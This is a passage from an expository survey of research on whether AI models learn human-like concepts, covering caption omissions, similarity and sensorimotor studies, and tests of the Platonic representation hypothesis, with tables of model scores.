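P is the number of parameters and S is the number of published works on the topic. α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, which would explain why the other two studies found straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

The idea behind the formula is that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them, so facts interfere with one another. Repeating a fact strengthens its signal, and a larger model has less interference. Ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, and ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08 across the four model families. The second figure probably understates the effect of repetition, because the number of works is an imperfect measure of it. The researchers acknowledge that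 their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

Forecasts from such curves can be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. No developer has trained a model close to that size, yet GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored nearly all the obscure facts in Calderon's test. The two tests differ, but better training has probably produced much of the improvement that, under the forecast, only more parameters could produce.

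Collecting text from another source may help less than expected. Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the correlations between the rankings were all at least 0.87. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies in four image collections. Although different developers had gathered and filtered the data in different ways, the same subjects tended to be common or rare in each dataset.

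### What captions leave out

Kinds of object at least have names that appear in captions. Kamath and colleagues studied four kinds of information that people tend to omit when they caption a picture:

- **Position.** People write "a cat and a dog" because "a cat left of a dog" gives the arrangement an importance it doesn't have. "Left" can also depend on whose viewpoint the writer takes.
- **Number.** Counting the objects in a picture takes effort.
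- **Absence.** Nobody looks at a picture of a dog and a cat and writes that there are no parrots.
- **Time.** If a boy has thrown a ball, it's too obvious to add that the ball will come down.

The researchers also estimated that only 0.1% of LAION-2B's captions contain usable information about absence and 0.2% about time. The figures given earlier were 0.1% for position and 1.7% for number, while the single word "black" appears in 3.2% of captions.

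To see whether size could make up for this, they tested 32 models from the OpenCLIP family. The models were trained on up to two billion image-caption pairs and saw between 3 and 34 billion examples, counting repeats. Each test showed a picture and asked which of several captions was correct. More training and larger models didn't improve results on position or time, and helped very slightly with negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

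OpenCLIP models did worse than chance on negation. Each question offered four captions saying that an object was "not" something, and only one was true. The models behaved as if "not" were absent, so they preferred the captions naming qualities that the object did have. The word also had little effect on the language models of 2020.

The table gives percentage scores for one of the larger OpenCLIP models and several models that write answers to questions about images. People score 100 on every test.

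| Model | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
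| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

### More data or different data?

The last four models in the table and two versions of Gemini 1.5 all scored above 90% on position. These six models date from 2024, and their developers hadn't fully disclosed their training data. Their scores show that the weakness on position is no longer common to all models, whatever caused it in OpenCLIP.

Size doesn't explain these scores well. Qwen2-VL has about as many parameters as its predecessor, Qwen-VL, which scored only 47.1% on position. Its developers changed both the model's design and its data, so we can't attribute the improvement to the data alone, but a model clearly needn't be enormous to do well. Size can still help on some tests. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 37.6% to 61.7% on position when it grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, although it hardly improved on the other tests. The evidence that scale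 doesn't help is strongest for OpenCLIP, whose models all learned from the same kind of captions in the same way.

Training data can also convey position without words. Phrases such as "left of" are less common in Molmo's training text than in LLaVA's (an estimated 2.2% versus 4.7%), but Molmo does much better on position. Its training data also include the coordinates of objects in pictures, which the search for these phrases didn't count.

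Kamath and colleagues tested whether different instructions would change what people write by paying online workers to caption 100 photographs. Some workers received the instructions used for earlier collections, and others received new ones that asked for all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
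|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (nothing specific) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for positions and counts) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo, used for Molmo (asks for positions and counts) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New (asks for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People could easily supply the missing information, but mostly did so only when asked for it specifically. When workers had to write captions of at least 50 words for 50 of the photographs, the shares that mentioned position and number roughly doubled, but none of the captions mentioned absence or time.

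The researchers then tested whether such data would improve a model. They trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that their new instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of training on data with only 6.9% counting. The improvement is small, and the researchers tested only counting. They took the added examples from an existing set of counting questions because they couldn't afford to collect new captions on that scale. The experiment still supports their claim that the model had lacked examples and that its design didn't prevent it from counting.

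Machine-written captions have the same problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training text, and the instructions asked for positions and counts. About half of the number words in the final data did not describe the picture, partly because GPT-4 made mistakes with counts.

### Why text corrects some omissions and captions don't

The colour of bananas is a general fact found in many kinds of text. A novelist may never write "yellow banana", but a shopping guide may say that bananas turn yellow as they ripen, and a children's book may use them to teach the word "yellow". A language model can use these texts to correct for the novelist's omission. Larger models have more capacity to learn from such scattered evidence, which would explain why accuracy on colours rose with model size.

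A cat's position in a photograph is specific to that photograph, so if the caption leaves it out, no other text will supply it. Other captions could still teach a model what "left of" looks like, but only if enough of them describe where things are. A language model can learn from text alone how people use "left" and "right" and still have no way to connect the words with an arrangement of shapes in a picture.

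Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because a tenth of one percent of two billion captions is still about two million, probably more than most kinds of object get. Kamath and colleagues point out that some words are also harder to learn from examples. Black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same colour, so a model that has seen many black things can recognise another. A picture taken before a football match has little in common with one taken before an exam, so each new example helps a model much less with the word "before".

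OpenCLIP's training task, matching pictures to captions within a large batch, adds another difficulty. If only one picture in the batch shows a cat and a dog, the words "cat" and "dog" are enough to find it, and the model gains nothing by learning what "left of" means. Even the few captions that mention position may therefore have little effect on what the model learns.

Writers in a general corpus have different purposes, so one may need to record a detail that bores another. But most people who caption pictures for the web want to tell readers what the picture is about, so they tend to leave out the same things.

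## How closely do the learned concepts match human ones?

People who have the concept of a banana know its colour, and they also judge that it is more like a mango than a boomerang and is a more typical fruit than an olive. Psychologists have measured such judgements for decades, and researchers now ask language models the same questions.

### Measuring a match

The simplest measure is a similarity judgement, in which someone rates how alike two things are. For example, a person and a model might each compare a lemon, a banana and a tennis ball, rating each pair from 1 to 7. In an odd-one-out task, people see three objects and choose the one least like the other two, so researchers also learn which pair seems most similar.

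| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon and banana | 6 | 6 |
| Lemon and tennis ball | 4 | 1 |
| Banana and tennis ball | 2 | 2 |

The person and the model both group the lemon with the banana, so both would choose the tennis ball as the odd one out. But the person has also noticed that the lemon and the tennis ball are both roundish and have similar colours, and the model's ratings don't reflect that.

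Researchers can detect the difference by comparing the whole pattern of similarities, a method called representational similarity analysis. They list the similarity of every pair according to the person, do the same for the model, and correlate the two lists. A common version uses only the rank order:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The person ranks the pairs 1, 2, 3 and the model ranks them 1, 3, 2. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical orders would give 1, and unrelated orders would give about 0 on average. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of pairs.

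The method compares how similar concepts are to one another within each system, so it works even if the two systems encode the concepts in completely different ways. Researchers can measure these similarities in a model from its answers or from distances between its internal representations.

An advantage of the odd-one-out task is that the third object supplies a context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, the milk and wine may go together as drinks.

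People also disagree with one another, so a perfect score isn't a fair target. Researchers usually estimate a ceiling from how well one group's judgements predict another's.

### Concepts from next-token prediction alone

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Meta's LLaMA3-70B trained only to predict the next token, so training on human feedback can't explain their results. They showed the model a series of descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the model's representation just before it produced the word as its concept of the moon.

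With 24 examples, the model gave exactly the right word for 89% of new descriptions. To check whether the model was just copying, the researchers gave it the test description as an example, paired with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

They then compared the representations with human judgements. Similarities between representations correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older model similar to word2vec. The representations placed 91% of objects in the category that people had chosen. For features rated within a category, such as the speed of animals, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature.

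The odd-one-out results were weaker. The model's representations predicted 52.4% of people's choices, a little over half of the way from chance (33.3%) to the estimated ceiling (67.7%). The predictions were least accurate when people had chosen by colour or texture, for example by grouping a lemon with a tennis ball. The comparison put the model at some disadvantage, because people had seen photographs and the model was given only descriptions.

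### Sixty-six dimensions

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied what models base their odd-one-out judgements on. They collected 4.7 million of these judgements about 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also accept images. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

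To find the dimensions behind the choices, the method gives every object a list of scores, none of them negative and most of them zero. If xᵢ is the list for object i, the predicted probability of choosing i and j as the most similar pair among i, j and k is

exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)].

The dot means multiplying the two objects' scores on each dimension and adding the results. Suppose the lemon and the banana each score 1.5 on one dimension, and neither shares any dimension with the tennis ball. The sums for the three pairs are then 2.25, 0 and 0, so the tennis ball should be the odd one out about 83% of the time. A computer adjusts all the scores until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible.

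Du and colleagues found 66 dimensions that people could make sense of. Some corresponded to kinds of thing, such as animals, and others to visual properties, such as fine-grained patterning. Nobody had specified animals as a category in advance. Scores on the dimensions also matched activity patterns in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but aren't identical to them. Xinhua (2025) also reports that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's.

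All 1,854 objects have English names, so the test can show that models organise named things much as people do. It can't reveal a category that would be useful to a model but that people never named, because people chose the objects as well as the training text.

### Birds, but not the best birds

A category also has an internal structure. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether models represent both the boundaries of categories and this finer structure. They examined more than 40 models using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s.

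To compare category boundaries, the researchers clustered each model's representations and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories. A score of 0 means a chance match and 1 a perfect one. Models scored about 0.55 at their best internal layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and did as well as or better than models a hundred times its size.

For typicality, they measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird". In most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. Among the models they highlight, BERT had the highest correlation, at 0.38.

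Shani and colleagues argue that language models compress information more aggressively than people do and lose nuance as a result. They computed a score that adds the information needed to specify a category to the spread of the items within it, and the models' clusters scored better than the human categories. But the models' clusters had a built-in advantage, because the researchers measured the spread in the models' own representations and the clustering program chooses groups that keep that spread small.

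The typicality result also depends on how researchers look for the concept. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (2026), Ogg, Bose and colleagues asked models to rate the similarity of every pair among 67 objects, as eight people had done earlier. GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.77. Most models matched people better on pairs from the same category, such as a cow and a goat, than on pairs from different categories, such as a cow and a phone. GPT-5-mini's correlation was 0.86 for same-category pairs and 0.63 for the others.

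This may be consistent with the finding that models miss the finer structure, despite the apparent contradiction. How similar a cow is to a goat is different from how typical each is of its category. Shani and colleagues' main typicality test also used representations from a model's input layer, before the model has processed any context, and they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5. A model's answers may reflect distinctions that are hard to find in its representation of a single word.

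*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) also found that how similar two concepts appeared to be for a model depended heavily on the task. Similarities calculated from the model's lists of features accounted for 78% of the variation in similarities calculated from people's odd-one-out choices, while those from its direct ratings of pairs accounted for only 14%. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

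### What a match can't decide

Models should group robins with penguins, as people do, whether the concepts come from the world or from the interests of the people who wrote the text. Stronger agreement with people on birds, food or furniture therefore wouldn't favour either conclusion.

Failures could be more informative if they follow a pattern. If the argument from selection is right, models should do worst on what people experience but seldom put into words. Bodily sensations are a good candidate. A recipe may include an instruction to knead dough for ten minutes, but probably not a description of how kneading feels in the shoulders.

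### Sensations and movements

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 English words. Hundreds of people had rated how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine each word's meaning was. Thousands more had rated how much they experienced it through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same questions. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how human beings experience each word.

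They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on qualities such as pleasantness and size, they found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those involved GPT-4. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.90 for pleasantness but only 0.58 for actions of the foot and leg.

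Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, got a much more favourable result with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the models to rate how similar two colours, sounds or flavours are, describing each in text. For colours they used hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The table gives the highest correlation with human judgements that any model achieved.

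| Sense | What people had compared | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

The data on pitch and consonants were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them. On both, the best model did about as well as people, whose agreement with one another was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4 also explained its pitch ratings in terms of octaves and frequency ratios.

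Both results can hold because the studies tested different things. Marjieh and colleagues asked about relations between stimuli within one sense, and people have written a great deal about some of these relations. Music theory covers octaves, and hex codes contain much of the information that determines how alike two colours look. The match was weaker for taste and timbre, which have no comparable notation. The 2025 study used ratings of how strongly a word such as "flower" involves the nose or the torso. People rarely have a reason to write about this outside psychology experiments.

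### Which gaps have closed?

The models in both studies are now old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer ones on two tasks. In the first, models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to qualities such as colour, taste, emotion and the movement of one's own body. In the second, they listed the first four things that came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". Another model then sorted these answers into senses and movements, emotions and other internal states, social content, and verbal associations. For each noun, the researchers compared the mix of answers from models with the mix from people.

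The table gives correlations with people's responses for some of the models.

| Model | Rating: senses | Rating: own movement | Rating: emotion and thought | Listing: abstract nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
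| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

The best models now rate sensory content about as well as people do. In several families, larger models did better, much as they did on the colours of bananas. Google's Gemma 3 scored −0.09 with 4 billion parameters and 0.70 with 27 billion. A large model can apparently learn to make these ratings from what people write about the senses, perhaps together with the images that many of these models also trained on.

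Ratings of movement show no such trend. The largest models often do worse than small ones. The content of their training text and their lack of a body are much the same for all the models, so neither easily explains the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have interpreted the question differently from Gemma.

The listing task produced the largest gap. No model scored above 0.38, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The nouns came from a German study, so translation may account for some of the mismatch. But a second experiment gave a similar result, with a best score of 0.37 and a ceiling of 0.92. For concrete nouns in that experiment, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53.

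The models rated emotion well when asked directly, so they had the information. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, Chlapanis and colleagues found that models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating the words and 32% when listing what came to mind. The models leave out feelings that people mention when asked for associations, much as people in the earlier caption experiment left out details that they could easily supply when asked.

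This could be because people writing about justice write more about courts and laws than about how injustice feels. But training after next-token prediction also contributes. Models without that later training matched people moderately better, although they showed the same general pattern.

### Unwritten, or impossible to learn without a body?

Qihui Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor match on movement. People may write about movement too rarely for models to learn about it from text. Or concepts of movement may depend on having a body, as some theories of the mind hold. To support the second explanation, they point out that damage to the brain's motor areas can impair people's processing of action words.

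Emotion ratings suggest that lacking a body doesn't explain every difference between models' concepts and human ones. Fear and excitement involve the heart and the stomach, but models rate how pleasant a word is almost exactly as people do. People write about what they like and dislike all the time. GPT-4 also matched people more closely on questions about the body when the questions concerned things people have practical reasons to describe. Its ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.66 for how much a word involves the hand and arm, but 0.88 on a separate set of ratings about grasping.

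People who have been blind from birth learn a good deal about colour from language. Ningyu Xu and colleagues note that these people's knowledge of colour still differs markedly from that of sighted people, and that the model's errors also concentrated on colour and texture. Blind people have bodies, so the similarity suggests that the differences depend on access to a particular kind of information, which a body usually provides.

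If that is right, supplying the information in another form should help. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how words relate to the senses and to movement. On a test set of 1,572 words, the match between the model's similarity structure and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, even though the model still had no body. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved its match on English words for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

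Training on ratings of some words improved the model's answers about others, so it probably already knew something relevant about those other words. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from the model not knowing how people use the rating scale. Training on similar information in question-and-answer form helped much less, which also suggests the form of the task matters. The ratings came from people with bodies, so the experiment shows only that the learner doesn't need a body of its own to reproduce them. Someone who thinks understanding "kick" requires being able to imagine kicking wouldn't accept a correct rating as proof of understanding.

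Images could also supply missing information, but the evidence from GPT-4 is conflicting. Qihui Xu and colleagues found that its improvement over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the qualities most closely related to vision, and they credit its training on images. Marjieh and colleagues found that it improved about as much on pitch and taste as on colour, and they credit better training on text. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how the two models differ to determine which explanation is right.

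The two explanations are also hard to separate because one helps to cause the other. Writers leave out what kneading feels like partly because their readers have arms and can find out. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory experience language already contains, and the answer probably differs between activities. Dance teachers and physiotherapists, for example, describe movements in detail that most writers leave out. If selection by writers causes the gap, models should match people better on those movements than on equally familiar ones that nobody describes in detail, but if the lack of a body causes it, they should do badly on both. None of these studies makes that comparison.

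Even clear evidence for selection would support only part of the argument. How much a flower involves the torso is a fact about people, so a mind without a torso might never form a concept of this involvement, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true of flowers.

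## Do models trained on other data reach the same concepts?

To test whether the concepts that language models share with people come from the world or from human writers, researchers can change where the training data come from. This is more direct than comparing language models with people, which can't settle the question. If models that learned from photographs, atomic coordinates or starlight reach the same concepts as models that learned from text, human writing can't be the only source of those concepts. But the test is weaker to the extent that people selected the other data too.

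### Pictures and their captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues argue that photographs and text are two projections of the same world, and that a model that predicts either one well enough recovers the structure behind both. They suggest three reasons for the convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

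To compare vision models with language models, the researchers looked at nearest neighbours among 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For a picture of a lighthouse, say, the method finds the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. It then finds the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to the lighthouse's caption. If two of those captions belong to two of those pictures, the lighthouse scores 0.2. In general, the score for item i is

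sᵢ = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where A(i) and B(i) are the sets of its k nearest neighbours in the two models. The overall score is the average over all items. Two unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1) on a collection of n items, which is 0.01 here.

Agreement reached 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared 1.6 of ten neighbours, about sixteen times as many as expected by chance. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

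The results also suggest that training on human words can raise a vision model's agreement with language models. CLIP, which learned from captions as well as pictures, agreed with language models more than the other vision models did. Its agreement fell after further training on sorting pictures into fixed classes.

According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers wanted to compare different kinds of data because stronger models trained on the same data may become more alike just by learning its quirks better. A vision model and a language model are less likely to have the same quirks.

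### How different data could lead to one representation

Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof for an idealised world. A learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together from those paired at random. It does best if the similarity between its representations of a and b equals, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, is positive when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose every event in the world produces one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence. Then any pair of events has the same probability as the corresponding pair of pictures and the corresponding pair of sentences, so models trained on pictures and models trained on sentences would learn the same similarities.

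The formula also cancels the effect of one kind of selection. Suppose a diarist writes an entry every day, mentioning rain on a fraction s of rainy days and her headaches on a fraction t of the days she has one, and that mentioning one doesn't affect whether she mentions the other. Rain and a headache then appear in the same entry with frequency s t P(rain, headache), while the product of their separate frequencies is s t P(rain) P(headache). Because s and t cancel in the ratio, the diary gives the true association between rain and headaches, however rarely she mentions either.

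The cancellation fails if she mentions rain mainly when it gives her a headache, because the connection then looks stronger in the diary than it is. Much of the selection in real text is like this. Breathing, for example, is linked with danger more often in text than in life.

*Reality and Practice* accepts both the convergence and the mathematics but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the endpoint in the proof is a statistic of how things occur together in whatever process generates the data. If people's choices are part of that process, models could converge perfectly on a representation that includes those choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only when each observation preserves all the information about the event, and captions don't.

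### Fifteen million pictures instead of a thousand

Among 1,024 assorted pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be a lorry in both models because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car, so the results would no longer match even though both are reasonable.

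In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for neighbours in larger collections, including one with 15 million captioned images from the web.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Single nearest | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone doesn't explain the fall. Most of the remaining matches between pictures and captions were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

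When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items, agreement stayed about the same whatever the size of the collection. The original test used the nearest ten items out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured agreement on broad groups, such as vehicles. That agreement remains in larger collections, but most of the evidence for agreement on finer distinctions disappears.

The trend with stronger language models changed too. With a million pairs, stronger models no longer had much advantage on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1%. The researchers also repeated the original small test with 55 language models. With strength measured by scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement worse than a flat average did. The trend partly continued when they measured strength by text prediction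 or everyday common sense instead. In the first version of the paper, in April 2026, they wrote that the trend did not hold for newer models, but they later revised this to say that it levels off.

Missing information in captions could explain the poor match on fine distinctions. A test of this idea used photographs from ImageNet, which are sorted into classes, and machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose as descriptions grew longer but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words.

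The baseline was the agreement between two vision models. Agreement between images and text reached 83 to 92% of that baseline on a measure that mostly reflects the broadest differences between pictures, but only 51 to 58% for the whole pattern of similarities. Six language models agreed almost perfectly with one another about which descriptions within a class were most alike (0.94 to 0.98), so their fine distinctions aren't just noise.

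Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models have overlapping *Umwelten*, or perceptual worlds, which share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Within a single ImageNet class, however, agreement between images and text reached 77 to 85% of the level for vision models, a higher share than for the whole pattern. This result fits their conclusion less well, because it means the disagreement can't lie only in the details within classes.

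### Better baselines and better captions

Other researchers have found that the scores depend on how they are calculated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can seem more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Suppose two representations have d₁ and d₂ independent dimensions of equal spread and nothing to do with each other. Over n items, the squared correlations between their dimensions still add up to about

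d₁d₂ / (n − 1),

so measures based on this sum rise with the width of the models. Depth matters as well, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings between items, measured how high the scores rose by chance, and used that level as the new zero. Most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that convergence weakens under stricter tests of distance, although it finds shared relations at both local and global scales. Koepke and colleagues reply that the neighbourhoods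 in Gröger's tests were also about 1% of a small collection, so even this "local" agreement may be about broad groups.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, defend the trend with stronger models. They tested 21 language models on several collections of pictures and compared each model's agreement with a vision model to its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

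| Captions | Correlation between exam score and agreement |
|---|---|
| Short, machine-written | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| Detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend therefore continues for newer models when captions describe the pictures well, even if the captions are short. It also appeared when the researchers measured the models' strength with science questions, but not with mathematics problems. With good captions, agreement exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Some pairs of models trained separately, one on pictures and the other on text, agreed more than the two halves of CLIP, which were trained to match pictures with text. But the collections contained only 1,024 picture-caption pairs, so the objection about fine distinctions still applies.

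They do show how much the measured agreement depends on what caption writers mention. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, tries to correct for this by using several captions of the same scene. In Kutlu's model, a language model's representation of a caption has one part that all captions of the scene share and another that is peculiar to that caption. The observed agreement is then

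observed agreement = corrected agreement × reliability of images × reliability of text,

where reliability is 1 if every observation of a scene gives the same representation and lower if they vary. Averaging over many captions raises the reliability of text towards 1. With single captions, a small sentence model with 22 million parameters agreed with a vision model more than any of the language models with 7 billion did. After the correction, it fell behind one family of language models on a set of video clips.

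Averaging captions can't restore something that every captioner leaves out. Kutlu states that the corrected score measures agreement with the caption people would be expected to write, not with the scene itself.

### Photographs also have authors

Margot Stakenborg's essay *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that images and text aren't independent sources of evidence. People decide what to photograph, how to frame it and which pictures to keep, and they build cameras to record roughly the light that human eyes can see. A vision model learns about cars from photographs people chose to take, just as a language model learns about them from what people chose to write. Agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence about the world than agreement between models trained on independent sources would be.

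Stakenborg accepts that models are converging. She thinks this is because their data describe the world at a human scale and come from human culture, and because neural networks share a bias toward certain solutions. Models trained on quantum simulations or protein folding might converge on something quite different. Adding such data to what models already learn from wouldn't fully remove the human influence, since people also design the instruments and decide what to measure.

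The picture-caption pairs used in these tests make image and language models even less independent as sources of evidence. Alexei Efros, who co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave* and once advised three of the four researchers who proposed the original hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. Much of what people see is harder to put into words, which is why they visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

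A commenter on Stakenborg's essay argues that shared data can't be the whole explanation, because the order in which things happen in the world also constrains what a model learns. Similarly, someone who photographs a dog chooses the dog, the angle and the moment, but the dog has four legs and its shadow falls away from the sun whatever the photographer chooses. Selection affects what appears in the data and how often, but many of the relations within each picture come from the world.

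Photographs could carry independent evidence in this way, but the argument doesn't show how much of the measured agreement comes from that evidence. To find out, researchers need data that people haven't framed or described.

### Video from a child's head

A camera strapped to a child's head records whatever the child faces, so no photographer chooses the images. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained vision models on about 200 hours of such video from one child, with no captions or labels. On average, the best models performed about 70% as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet. They also learned broad categories of objects.

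The result weakens the idea that useful visual categories depend on people choosing good pictures. Nobody composed these shots, and a camera on a child's head often records floors and walls. But the child turned towards things that interested them, in rooms that adults had filled with toys and furniture. The researchers also tested the models only on categories that people had named, so any new category a model learned would not have shown up in the results.

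In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from one child, together with transcripts of what adults said to the child. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It learned to match many words to the right objects from very little data, but the adults had chosen which objects to name.

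Neither study compared its models' neighbours with those of a language model. The studies show that a model can learn people's categories from a less carefully chosen view of the world, but not that it would learn the same categories if its training data included no human homes.

### Molecules, materials and proteins

People rarely photograph atoms, and few have everyday concepts for the energy of a crystal. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models that represent molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of letters and symbols that records which atoms are bonded. Others receive the 3D position of every atom and predict the energy and forces.

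On small molecules, models that read strings agreed with models that used atomic positions more than language models agreed with vision models in the original work of Huh and colleagues. On proteins, the agreement between models that read sequences and models that used three-dimensional structures was nearly twice as strong as on small molecules. As models got better at predicting the energy of materials, their representations became more like those of the best model.

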